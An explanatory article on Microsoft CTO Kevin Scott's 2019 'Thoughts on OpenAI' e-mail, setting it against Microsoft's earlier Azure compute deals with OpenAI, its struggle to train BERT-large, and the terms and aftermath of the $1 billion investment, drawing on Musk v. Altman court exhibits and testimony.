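# Kevin Scott's 2019 "Thoughts on OpenAI" e-mail to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates

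## Who was involved, and how did Microsoft see OpenAI before June 2019?

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent the e-mail "Thoughts on OpenAI" to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates at 7:16 a.m. on 12 June 2019, according to the header in Internal Tech Emails' *Microsoft CTO*. He wrote that Microsoft was years behind Google in training large AI models. Six weeks later, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, the lab that went on to release ChatGPT. People cite the e-mail for its candour and timing, and Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, took it as evidence of how badly Google and OpenAI had spooked the company. Less than eighteen months before he sent it, Scott had seen little reason to give OpenAI any more help.

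### The people and the labs

Nadella had been Microsoft's chief executive since 2014. Gates, its co-founder, still sat on the board and advised Nadella. Nadella forwarded the e-mail to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. They had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people in every kind of intellectual work. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recounts this in a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

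Google had two well-known AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. It bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014, and Google Brain was an internal branch that has since closed, according to Hypebeast's *Microsoft CTO Was "Very Worried" About Google's AI Progress*. In a 2025 deposition, Nadella agreed with a lawyer that Google had led machine learning by a wide margin in about 2015, according to the transcript quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. So Microsoft already knew about Google's lead by 2019.

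### Training, parameters and games

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train a model by running it over large amounts of data, measuring how far its output is from the output they want, adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeating. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there is so much of it that they spread the work over many processors, usually GPUs (chips originally made for graphics). The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. Larger models need more processors, fast connections between them, and staff who can keep a long training run from failing.

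BERT, which Google published in October 2018, is a language model, meaning a model trained on text. Google trained it to predict words removed from sentences, and engineers could then adapt it to tasks such as answering questions. The larger version, BERT-large, has about 340 million parameters.

Reinforcement learning, the method behind the game-playing systems of the time, trains a system with rewards and penalties instead of correct answers. The system tries actions, and training shifts its parameters towards those that earned more reward. Games suit this method because they are closed worlds with a clear objective and reward, as Nadella explained in his deposition, according to PC Gamer. DeepMind worked on the board game Go. OpenAI picked Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other, with nearly 120 characters to choose from and much of the other side's position hidden.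 According to the Computer History Museum's *Playing Games With AI*, OpenAI chose it for that complexity.

But the system has to play an enormous number of games. OpenAI Five, the five-player version, played 180 years' worth of Dota against itself every day, and OpenAI said the training took 256 GPUs and 128,000 ordinary processor cores, figures that PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2* repeats. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to get computing on that scale from someone else, and for a while Microsoft supplied much of it at a steep discount.

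### Cheap computing, 2016 to January 2018

Hours after OpenAI announced its launch in December 2015, Nadella asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part, and remarked that "AWS seems to have sneaked in there." AWS is Amazon Web Services, the main rival of Microsoft's cloud computing business, Azure. OpenAI was then running its research on Amazon's cloud under a contract that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million and was due for renewal in September 2016. GeekWire, a Seattle news site, found Nadella's message among more than 200 documents, many of them newly public exhibits in Musk's lawsuit.

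Nadella approached Altman. By late August Altman was telling Musk that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years, and in November the two organisations announced that OpenAI would use Azure as its primary cloud. OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million of Azure services, which is consistent with Altman's figure, and its rate was $0.24 per GPU hour against a list price of $1.15, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million over the three years. In return, according to GeekWire's description of an internal slide deck from August 2016, it hoped for "thought leadership" in AI, a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPU service, and an audience of developers and startups that Azure did not yet reach.

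Within a year OpenAI wanted more computing, and in June 2017 Musk telephoned Nadella to ask for help with Dota 2. Accounts of the result differ. Musk's lawyers state in a court filing, quoted by PC Gamer, that Nadella agreed to supply additional discounted computing. Musk wrote to colleagues only that there was a good chance Microsoft would do it, and he put the need at 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft probably did provide some help, because when OpenAI's bot beat the professional player Danil "Dendi" Ishutin in a one-on-one match that August, Nadella sent congratulations and Musk replied that he would make sure people knew about Microsoft's help.

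Microsoft refused OpenAI's next request. Later in August, Altman proposed a joint effort on the full five-a-side game. He guessed that it would need about $300 million of computing at Azure list prices, five times the value of the 2016 deal, and said OpenAI could fund some of that "but not that much." Nadella forwarded the message to his cloud executives, and a growing group discussed it until January 2018. Trial lawyers put the thread into evidence in 2026.

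The first reason the proposal failed was its cost. Brett Tanzer, an Azure vice-president, pointed out that OpenAI would use up its three-year allowance in half the time. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, thought the attention that Altman and Musk attracted would help the business, and he was willing to book a reasonable loss as a marketing expense. Then he saw the analysis of gross margin, which is revenue less the direct cost of providing the service. The deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million over the current contract, he wrote in the e-mail that PC Gamer quotes, "which frankly makes it a non-starter." That was ten times the projected loss on the 2016 deal. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* reports that Zander told Nadella the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of new revenue to justify such numbers, and that it had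 to be revenue Microsoft could not get more efficiently some other way.

Altman came back with a different offer, to share OpenAI's technology and intellectual property with Xbox, Microsoft's games division, in exchange for a larger sponsorship of the Dota research. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not pay for the extra $35 million to $50 million of Azure credits OpenAI requested.

By January 2018 the executives were asking more broadly what Microsoft got out of OpenAI. On 10 January Nadella wrote that OpenAI was clearly pushing AI further than anyone inside Microsoft or among its partners, and that Musk was telling people it was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. But Microsoft was only renting out hardware at a discount, and nothing from the research flowed back into its own work. Nadella also admitted that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing, according to Sherwood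 News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work*.

Scott was blunter. He was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", saw little marketing benefit from the collaboration so far, and complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", a role he said did not interest the company. A customer that wants only processors can get them from any cloud company and teaches the seller nothing about building AI. Scott listed some scenarios that would have changed his mind, but thought none of them likely.

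Harry Shum, the head of Microsoft's AI research, agreed with him. Shum had visited OpenAI about a year before and had seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. Some of the resistance also came from preferences about what kind of AI work to support. Zander noted that the marketing staff understood Nadella's earlier guidance to mean that Microsoft did not want to promote "machines beating humans". Eric Horvitz, a senior AI researcher at the company, had tried to interest Brockman in systems that extend human abilities, but after a friendly call he sensed little enthusiasm for the idea. He suspected that the Dota project served Musk's wish to show people why they should worry about AI.

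Nobody in the thread seems to have thought OpenAI worthless, and the executives worried about where it would go next. Scott granted that it was recruiting well and gaining credibility fast, but doubted that its goodwill alone was worth the price. He also feared it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as it left. One colleague's worst case was that OpenAI would do both and then produce a major innovation that a competitor would share in. PC Gamer attributes that message to Zander, and Sherwood News attributes it to Horvitz. Whoever wrote it recognized that the decision was about more than a discount on GPUs, because Microsoft could lose early access to whatever OpenAI might invent.

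Microsoft let the deal go anyway, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google. The executives had been watching the wrong rival.

### The donors e-mail and the capped-profit company

Altman kept talking to Microsoft. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left OpenAI's board, Altman shared a plan for a commercial venture to sell AI training hardware and related services. Nadella circulated it, and on 7 March Scott replied, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He added that he could not imagine they had paid to gather machine-learning talent in an open effort only for OpenAI to "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back."

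Eight years later, Musk's lawyers relied heavily on those sentences to argue that Microsoft knew before it invested that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit mission. Scott testified about them in May 2026. According to GeekWire, which followed the hearing by audio stream, he said he had been asking whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue the plans it was pitching, not making a larger point about its mission. He said both companies were behind Google, OpenAI had just left Azure for Google, and he worried that the talks would be "a big distraction." He also said the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a Microsoft board member, not Musk.

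The part about distraction fits the irritation in Scott's January messages. The part about Hoffman fits the text less well, because Scott wrote of "donors" in the plural and Musk was among the largest, having given about $38 million in all. Microsoft's slides from 2016 had named Musk as a founder and co-chair. Scott also testified that he did not know at the time whether OpenAI released its technology as open source. On cross-examination, Musk's lawyer produced an earlier e-mail in which Horvitz had told Scott that sharing its work openly was a basic tenet of OpenAI, and Scott confirmed that he had received it. This evidence doesn't prove that Scott was thinking of Musk, but it suggests that he knew in March 2018 what OpenAI had promised as an open nonprofit and saw that a closed business would fit poorly with that promise.

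Whatever concerns Scott had about Hoffman went away later that year, at a dinner in Menlo Park with Altman and the retired Microsoft executive Craig Mundie. Scott testified that he learned at the dinner that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit entity and joining the nonprofit's board. He also learned that OpenAI was raising $500 million, and that Altman was leaving Y Combinator, a startup investment firm, to run the lab full time. Scott called the new entity's "capped profit" structure "surprising and interesting" and said he had never come across one before.

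OpenAI's founders had worried since 2017 that AGI would cost more than donations could cover. A charity cannot sell shares, so on 11 March 2019 they announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. The nonprofit stayed in control. Employees and investors could earn a return up to a limit, and profits beyond it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company, according to testimony cited in Gonzalez Rogers's order on FindLaw.

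An OpenAI representative testified that the cap was "north of $250 billion", and that the company had to reach it before the nonprofit shared in the residual returns. In July 2019, as Microsoft was finishing its deal, Hood wrote in an e-mail to Nadella and Scott, quoted by GeekWire, that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she found it neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

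The new structure gave Microsoft something to invest in, which OpenAI had not offered as a nonprofit asking for cheap GPUs. It did not resolve the objections of January 2018, when Scott and Shum had looked at OpenAI's research and seen no breakthrough coming. In December 2018, Musk told Altman and Brockman that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google was 0%, "Not 1%", as PC Gamer quotes him. Scott testified that even after the dinner in Menlo Park, Microsoft had to do substantial technical, financial and legal checks before it could commit. Yet by mid-June 2019, he and Hood were asking the board for $1 billion.

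## What does the public part of the e-mail say?

Scott explained in the e-mail why he had come to take the AI labs seriously, but only about 370 words of what he wrote are public. The court exhibit, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), has four pages, each stamped "HIGHLY CONFIDENTIAL" and marked with the exhibit number DX0680. Page one has Nadella's same-day reply at the top, then Scott's header, a redaction, two paragraphs of his text and another redaction. Page two has one legible paragraph between redactions, and pages three and four have nothing legible except the stamps.

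The subject line is "Re: Thoughts on OpenAI", so Scott was answering an earlier message, which is not public. E-mail programs usually copy the earlier message below the reply, so some of the blacked-out text on the last two pages may be from that message. The public copy therefore doesn't show how long Scott's own message was.

### From games to language models

The legible text starts with three labs: OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, the last two of them Google's. Scott was interested in the scale of their ambition, which was "driving everything from datacenter design to compute silicon". His list runs roughly from hardware to software and also includes the networks that join machines, ways of dividing one job among many machines, the numerical routines that adjust a model's parameters, the compilers that turn code into instructions for a chip, and the tools that researchers program with.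 He seems to mean that a lab trying to train a model too big for its current equipment has to improve many of these together, and can then use all the improvements for the next model. In January 2018 he had complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a pile of GPUs, but now he was interested in how the demands of labs like OpenAI changed the computing systems they used.

He then wrote that he had been "highly dismissive of their efforts" when the labs were only competing to see whose reinforcement-learning system could manage "the most impressive game-playing stunt", and he called this "a mistake". He was indeed dismissive in his messages from January 2018, although more because of the poor return for Microsoft than because of the games.

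Scott changed his view when all three labs took the infrastructure they had built and used it for NLP models "that we couldn't easily replicate". NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. OpenAI had released a language model, GPT, in June 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) made the smaller of Google's two BERT models the same size as GPT to compare the two. The larger model, BERT-large, scored 80.5 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while GPT scored 72.8. Microsoft had more at stake in language models than in Dota because it sold a search engine, an e-mail service and a word processor.

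Scott went looking for the "capability gaps" between Google and Microsoft in model training, and as he did so he "got very, very worried."

### Six months to copy BERT

Scott gave the example of Microsoft's attempt to train its own BERT-large. He wrote that the company had "the template for the model" but still needed about six months "because our infrastructure wasn't up to the task". Google had had BERT for at least six months before that, so he concluded that by the time Microsoft could train a model with 340 million parameters, Google had had a year to get BERT into production and move on to larger models.

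The template was unusually complete. Devlin and colleagues had published the model's dimensions (24 layers and 340 million parameters, the number Scott quotes), its training text (800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia), and the share of words and word fragments to hide at random during training (15%). On 2 November 2018, Devlin and Chang (2018) announced in *Open Sourcing BERT* the release of the code and of models that Google had already trained.

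Because of those finished models, Microsoft could use BERT without waiting six months. Anyone could download one and adapt it to a task in a few hours on a single GPU, and Devlin and Chang expected that most researchers in the field would never need to train one from scratch. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, adapted BERT to its own tasks. Microsoft spent the six months learning to make such a model itself. Rangan Majumder, a manager at Bing, said the team wanted to do this because some of its tasks used text unlike BERT's training text and because it wanted to experiment with the model's design.

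Microsoft released the Bing team's training recipe on 17 July 2019, five weeks after the e-mail. According to Microsoft, a full run took six days on 64 Nvidia V100 GPUs. OpenAI Five had used four times as many GPUs. Training Google's original model took four days on TPUs, the company's own machine-learning chips, according to Devlin's lecture slides, *BERT*. If one run takes less than a week, most of the six months must have been spent getting a run to work.

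The hard part is coordinating the processors. According to Devlin's slides, each training step uses a batch of 131,072 words, and training takes a million steps, or about 40 passes through the whole text. When this work is split across many GPUs, each GPU processes a share of the batch and computes adjustments to the parameters. The system must then combine the adjustments and update every copy of the model before the next step begins. The Bing team's recipe also included two methods of saving memory and time. Gradient accumulation adds up the adjustments from several small batches before applying them, which imitates a batch too large for the GPUs' memory. Mixed precision does part of the arithmetic with shorter, less exact numbers.

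A mistake in such a system can leave a worse model at the end without stopping the run, and the Bing engineers warned that this could happen even after expert tuning. Their colleague Saurabh Tiwary called it "non-trivial" to match the quality of Google's release on GPUs. Devlin and Chang described TPUs as the missing piece that had made BERT work so well, because the chips let them experiment and debug quickly. Both companies were advertising cloud services in these posts, but their engineers agreed with Scott that a published design was not enough without the infrastructure to train it.

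Microsoft's post doesn't give a figure for how long the whole effort took, so the six-month figure comes only from Scott. It is consistent with the dates, since Google released the code a little over seven months before he sent the e-mail.

Google's head start is harder to reconcile with the publication dates. If Microsoft began as soon as Google published BERT in October 2018, Google must have had the model by April. But Google's researchers matched the smaller BERT to GPT, which OpenAI released in June. Either Google had an earlier version in the spring, or Microsoft began nearer the end of the year. June 2018 to June 2019 is about the longest period consistent with the published models, so Scott's "year" is possible but generous. Nothing legible in the e-mail explains how he knew what Google had before it published.

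### Search and Gmail

Scott thought Microsoft could already see the results in its "competitive analysis" of Google's products. He wrote that one of the question-answering metrics the company watched had "just jumped by 10 percentage points on Google Search because of BERT-like models."

The metric is presumably something like the share of test questions that a search engine answers correctly on its results page, so a jump of ten points would take Google from, say, 50% to 60%. Scott did not name the metric or give a starting level, and we have only his word for the figure. Ten points would be a large gain. On SQuAD, an academic test of question answering, Devlin and colleagues beat the previous best score by 1.5 points in one version of the test and 5.1 in another. A search engine replacing older software could have gained more.

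The cause of the jump is less certain than the jump itself. On 25 October 2019, more than four months after Scott credited "BERT-like models" with the improvement, Google announced that it was using BERT in Search (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*). Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* gave the example of a search about whether a Brazilian traveller to the US needs a visa. Google's older software had missed the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. Google expected BERT to help with one in ten English-language searches in the US, and was also using it for featured snippets, the short answers that appear above the ordinary results. It added that it was serving search results with its latest TPUs for the first time.

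Scott could still have been right in June. He wrote "BERT-like", and Google may well have been running smaller or experimental models of that kind before it announced anything. But as an outsider, Microsoft could measure an improvement in Google's answers and had to infer the cause.

According to Microsoft's *Bing delivers its largest improvement in search experience using Azure GPUs* (2019), Bing had been using large transformer models (BERT is also a transformer) since April, two months before Scott's e-mail and six months before Google's announcement. These models gave Bing its biggest improvement in quality in a year.

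Putting BERT into Bing took a separate engineering effort, because a search engine has to run its model almost instantly on a vast number of queries. Bing's engineers tested a BERT cut down to three layers on ordinary processors. Each calculation took 77 milliseconds, so a single improvement to search would have needed tens of thousands of servers. The engineers then rewrote the model for GPUs, and by November 2019 Microsoft was using more than 2,000 GPU machines to run over a million BERT calculations a second. Scott does not mention Bing's progress in the legible text. Both Google and Microsoft had such models in their search engines, and the gap he described was in training them.

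His other example was Gmail's auto-complete, which suggests the rest of a sentence as the user types. Scott called it "scarily good" and especially useful in the mobile app. He gave no measurements, so this is the impression of one well-informed user.

The quality of Gmail's auto-complete also shows little about BERT in particular. BERT fills gaps using the words on both sides, whereas someone typing an e-mail has usually written only the words on the left. Devlin and colleagues noted that left-to-right transformers, which OpenAI used for GPT, are the kind suited to generating text. Scott may have meant that Google was getting good at language models of every sort.

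### Microsoft's own teams

The legible paragraph on page two is about staff. Scott wrote that Microsoft had "very smart ML people" in Bing and in its vision and speech teams. But the core groups working on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that BERT belongs to, were "very small" inside each of these teams, and "their ambitions have also been constrained". He did not explain who or what had constrained them in any part now public. Microsoft was starting to give these groups more resources, but he warned that they would still have to "go through a learning process to scale up". The BERT episode fits this warning, since the Bing team needed months to learn how to do something that then took 64 GPUs less than a week.

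Scott ended the paragraph with his broadest claim: "we are multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale." He used "ML scale" to mean the ability to train and run large machine-learning models, including the hardware, software and people this takes. He did not name the competition, but Google is the only company he compared with Microsoft in the legible text.

Scott's "multiple years" is a much bigger gap than the BERT example supports. By his count, Google had a one-year lead on that model, and Microsoft could now train it. He may still have been right about the wider gap, because Google had been free to work on larger models while Microsoft struggled with this one, and a team that has just managed to copy one design isn't close to producing the next. But the public text contains no calculation to support the phrase, and his account of the small, constrained teams also depends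 on his word. The board memo that Scott and Hood wrote the same month makes a similar case, describing Microsoft as "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, according to GeekWire, but it isn't independent support because Scott co-wrote it.

### What the legible text leaves out

The public part of the e-mail has very little about OpenAI, although the subject line is "Thoughts on OpenAI". Scott names the lab once, in the list with DeepMind and Google Brain. He does not discuss its researchers or its new capped-profit company, or explain what OpenAI could do for Microsoft that Microsoft could not do itself.

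Scott also does not explicitly recommend an investment, name a sum or set out deal terms in the legible paragraphs. GeekWire describes the e-mail as citing Google's progress as one reason to invest in OpenAI. The subject line and Nadella's approving reply make that a sensible reading, but on their own the legible paragraphs would support spending more on Microsoft's own teams and data centres equally well.

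The public part of the e-mail does not mention AI safety or OpenAI's mission, though Scott had asked in March 2018 whether the lab's donors knew of its commercial plans. He was "very, very worried" about Microsoft's weakness in training models, not about any danger from the models. He may have discussed these subjects in the redacted passages, which take up more than half of the exhibit.

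## Did the e-mail lead to Microsoft's $1 billion investment?

The e-mail probably did not lead to the investment by itself. Microsoft and OpenAI had been discussing an investment for months when Scott wrote, and Nadella seems to have wanted one already. The dates and Nadella's reply make it hard to accept Confino's claim that the exchange would "ultimately kick-start" Microsoft's AI investment. More likely, the e-mail helped Nadella and Scott explain a choice they favoured at a time when they needed the board to approve it.

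Most of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft was a defendant until May 2026, when the jury dismissed the claims as untimely, CBS News reported. Musk's side chose many of the documents to support its case, and Scott and Nadella testified while their company had money at stake. Documents written in 2019 are therefore better evidence of people's reasons at the time than the later testimony.

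### From November 2018 to July 2019

Scott was describing OpenAI to Nadella as an investment about seven months before the e-mail. In November 2018, after the dinner with Altman, he told Nadella that OpenAI's new structure offered "a commercial vehicle for monetizing Open AI IP" and returns "capped at $500B", according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. In April 2019 Altman texted Musk to ask if he had time to talk about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. The text doesn't show how far the talks had progressed, but it shows they had begun at least six weeks before the e-mail.

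Scott sent the e-mail on the morning of 12 June, and Nadella answered the same day. Scott and Hood also sent Microsoft's board a memo asking it to approve $1 billion. GeekWire dates the memo only to June 2019, so it could have come before or after the e-mail. An internal OpenAI memo from the same month described the approval rights Microsoft would get with its investment, which suggests the two sides had worked out some of the terms by then.

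Hood was still commenting on the profit cap on 14 July. Altman visited Microsoft's campus the next day, and the companies announced the deal on 22 July, forty days after the e-mail. Scott testified that Microsoft first had to do substantial technical, financial, legal and governance checks, so forty days would have been very quick if the e-mail had started the process.

### Nadella's reply

Nadella replied to Scott and copied Hood. He called Scott's message a "very good email" that explained "why I want us to do this" and "why we will then ensure our infra folks execute." Below that, he added only a short note to Hood, "Amy - fyi".

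Nadella praised Scott for explaining something that Nadella wanted, which he called "this". He didn't write that Scott had persuaded him or ask whether Microsoft should go ahead. The legible parts of their exchange don't define "this", but GeekWire takes it to mean the OpenAI investment, and the subject line and timing support that. Nadella could have written the same words an hour after changing his mind. But he had known about the possible investment since November, and Altman was already discussing it with Musk in April, so Nadella had probably made up his mind before that morning.

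Copying Hood on the reply also makes sense if Nadella had already decided to invest. As finance chief, she had to help justify the spending, and her name was on the request to the board. Nadella did not include Gates on the reply, though Gates had received Scott's message.

The second half of Nadella's sentence is about Microsoft's own staff. "Infra" means infrastructure, the data centres, networks and software behind Azure, and the word "then" puts the staff's work after the investment. Buying a stake in OpenAI would not fix the weakness Scott had described. Microsoft had needed six months to train BERT-large because its infrastructure wasn't good enough, and OpenAI would bring larger models to the same cloud. Nadella also had some reason to doubt that Azure's managers would give OpenAI priority, since in 2017 they had turned down its request for more computing. He seems to have wanted the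 investment to force an overhaul of Azure, and he expected Scott's account of the gap with Google to justify both the investment and the overhaul.

### What Scott and Hood told the board

The board memo is the fullest account from the time of Microsoft's reasons for investing. According to GeekWire, Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead using its own AI training infrastructure, which it did not share with competitors, and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. In an appendix, he wrote that Microsoft's "gaps in experience and talent" would make building its own programme "time-consuming and risky."

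Scott also argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload". A workload is a job that a customer runs on a cloud company's machines. Most are fairly small, such as a shop's website or a company's payroll database, and can run on whichever servers are free. Training a very large model is a single job that uses thousands of processors for weeks, and one slow connection or broken machine can delay the whole job.

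Engineers who serve only ordinary customers rarely see the problems that very large computing jobs cause. With OpenAI on Azure, Microsoft's engineers would learn where the network became congested, which chips to buy and how to restart a failed run without losing days of work. Microsoft could then use the improved machines and software for its own AI teams and rent them to other customers. Google already had DeepMind and Google Brain running jobs of this size.

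Zander had made this argument in August 2017, when he was weighing Altman's request for the Dota project. He wrote that the project's scale would be "a good forcing function for the fleet", meaning Azure's servers, and would help with Microsoft's supply chain. He still refused to "take a complete bath to do it", as GeekWire quotes him. Microsoft would have received mostly publicity for its losses in 2017, but in 2019 it could get a share of OpenAI's profits and a licence to its technology as well as a demanding customer.

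Nadella gave a similar account of the change when he testified in May 2026. As OpenAI's computing bills rose in 2018, he said, "we were no longer comfortable considering it a marketing expense." Nadella agreed when Musk's lawyer asked whether he had at some point decided it was time to move from charity to business, according to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*.

The memo and the legible parts of the e-mail have a lot in common. In both, Scott described Google's lead in training and Microsoft's trouble reproducing Google's work, and he thought Microsoft had too few people with the right experience. His interest in how the labs' ambition shaped their data centres and chips is close to the argument for a frontier workload. He warned in the e-mail that Microsoft's own teams would need time to learn, and used the same problem in the memo as a reason to pay OpenAI.

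But in the memo, Scott and Hood named a sum, and Scott explained why investing in OpenAI was better than spending the money inside Microsoft. Neither step appears in the public version of the e-mail, though Scott may have made the same case to Nadella and Gates in the redacted passages. The overlap shows that Scott was using one set of arguments that month. It doesn't show that he developed them in the e-mail and then reused them in the memo, because the memo may have come first.

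### Gates's objection

Gates preferred to keep the work inside Microsoft. Nadella testified in his deposition that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own" instead of making such a large bet on OpenAI. Nadella later recalled in a YouTube interview that Gates had told him, "you're going to burn this billion dollars", according to Business Chief's *Why Bill Gates Warned Microsoft’s CEO Over OpenAI Investment*.

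Gates also had doubts about the technology. In 2023 Nadella was working on a book about AI, since left unpublished, and a draft chapter became an exhibit in Musk's case. According to the draft, which Heath quotes, Gates had long wanted a capable AI assistant but was sceptical that large language models were the way to build one. The draft is describing August 2022, so it isn't clear whether he held that view in 2019.

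Gates's preference for in-house work may explain why Scott sent him the e-mail. If Gates was asking why Microsoft couldn't do this itself, Scott answers him in the paragraph about the company's small deep-learning teams. Nadella did not say when Gates raised his objection, so this is a guess. If it is right, Scott was trying to win over a sceptical director, which fits Nadella's praise for how well the e-mail explained what he wanted.

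The e-mail may not have persuaded Gates, since Nadella still remembered him as an opponent of the investment years later. The board approved it anyway. Nadella said in the interview that it was "not that hard to convince anyone" that the field was important and that the investment was risky.

### Language models, Azure and Amazon

Microsoft had reasons to invest besides fear of Google. Nadella said in his deposition that he and Scott eventually drove the decision because they had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than the other approaches of the time. He testified after ChatGPT had made the investment look very good, so hindsight may have influenced his account. The e-mail partly supports him, because Scott wrote that he changed his mind when the labs moved from games to language. But Scott credited all three labs with that move, and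 every example in the legible text came from Google. OpenAI was perhaps the only one of the three that Microsoft could buy a stake in, since Google owned the other two.

At the trial, Nadella put more weight on access to OpenAI's technology, which he said was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, according to Piedmont Exedra. A company worried about its ability to build large models would want that access, so this motive is hard to separate from the fear of falling behind.

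Hood saw the deal as a source of revenue. In her e-mail of 14 July she wrote that the profit cap was neither very constraining nor very altruistic, and added "that is Sam's call on his cap". She was probably thinking of Microsoft's own limit of $20 billion. The limit for all investors together was more than $250 billion, and far more than 90% of public companies were worth less than that. If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to earn much more from Azure than from any capped return on its shares. The more successful OpenAI became, the more computing it would have to buy, and Microsoft would be the only seller. Scott had argued that OpenAI, as a customer, would teach Microsoft how to build a better cloud, and Hood added that the same customer could become very profitable.

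Microsoft's earlier worry about Amazon probably mattered too, although the evidence is weaker. In January 2018 Tanzer had told Nadella that OpenAI's people had been seen "across the lake", meaning near Amazon's Seattle headquarters. None of the 2019 messages quoted in the press mentions Amazon. But Microsoft got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, ensuring that OpenAI could not take that business to Amazon.

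In an October 2022 exchange with colleagues that Heath reproduces, Altman wrote that Reid Hoffman had been "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done". Hoffman sat on both organisations' boards and was an investor in OpenAI. Altman may have been generous, because he was listing Hoffman's good points in an argument about whether Hoffman had betrayed them by starting a rival lab. Still, his account gives a large role to someone Scott doesn't mention in the legible part of the e-mail.

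### Cause, justification or preparation

The worry that Scott described in the e-mail, as distinct from the e-mail itself, probably helped cause the investment. In January 2018 Scott had been one of the main sceptics about OpenAI, but by June 2019 he was asking the board to fund it. One reason he gave the board was the gap with Google that had worried him in the e-mail.

But Nadella didn't need the e-mail to learn any of this. Scott worked directly with him, and a Microsoft team had just spent about six months on BERT. Nadella also testified that he had been dissatisfied with Microsoft's progress in AI, both in absolute terms and relative to competitors, although he added that a chief executive should always be dissatisfied. Microsoft would very likely have invested without the e-mail.

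Nadella's reply is the best evidence that the e-mail justified a choice he already favoured, but it is short, and "I want" doesn't mean that Microsoft had committed. The board still had to agree, and Hood was still discussing terms a month later. Nadella may have been leaning towards the deal when Scott's argument settled his remaining doubts. In that case, the e-mail would have played a small part in the decision, much smaller than "kick-start" suggests.

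The e-mail may also have helped prepare the board's decision. Hood received it in the month when she and Scott made their request, and Gates was a director. She and Scott could have reused the e-mail's arguments in the memo if the memo came later, or Scott may have been answering Gates's questions about the memo if it came earlier. Both are plausible, and the memo's exact date would rule one out. Nadella's "fyi" to Hood doesn't mention the board, so the only evidence for a link is the timing and the similar arguments.

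### The terms

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal in July 2019 without disclosing its exact terms. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, that the companies would develop supercomputing technology together, and that Microsoft would be OpenAI's preferred partner for turning its work into products. Scott had argued privately for catching up with Google, whereas in the joint press release Altman called the creation of AGI the most important technological development in human history, and Nadella said he wanted to "democratize AI" while keeping safety at the centre.

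Gonzalez Rogers set out the main terms in her January 2026 order, available on FindLaw. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI LP in return for a convertible stake and the right to up to $20 billion of the profits. In a separate agreement, Microsoft promised to build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models and became the only cloud provider for both the company and the nonprofit. It also got the exclusive right to sell products based on one OpenAI model for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. Microsoft got no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI.

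Microsoft also had an option to invest a second billion dollars. Musk's lawyers say Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion, and that the company chose to start with $1 billion because a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". The $2 billion may have been the first payment and the option combined. If the lawyers are right about the motive, Microsoft wanted products from OpenAI quickly, as well as the lessons for Azure that Scott had emphasised.

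The deal also let Microsoft block major decisions by OpenAI's company, such as a merger or a change of structure. These decisions needed approval from investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, according to GeekWire.

### The supercomputer and the later investments

Microsoft's infrastructure staff followed through, and within six months the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer. OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, the language model that Microsoft licensed exclusively in 2020. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021, unannounced at the time, and $10 billion in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That brought its total commitment to $13 billion.

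Microsoft spent far more on building for OpenAI than on its shares. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, would pass $100 billion by June 2026. Hood was right to expect a lot of business for Azure, because in 2025 OpenAI agreed to spend $250 billion on it. At about the same time, Microsoft's stake of about 27% was worth around $135 billion, according to Business Chief. That isn't directly comparable with the $250 billion, because Microsoft has to pay for the computing it sells.

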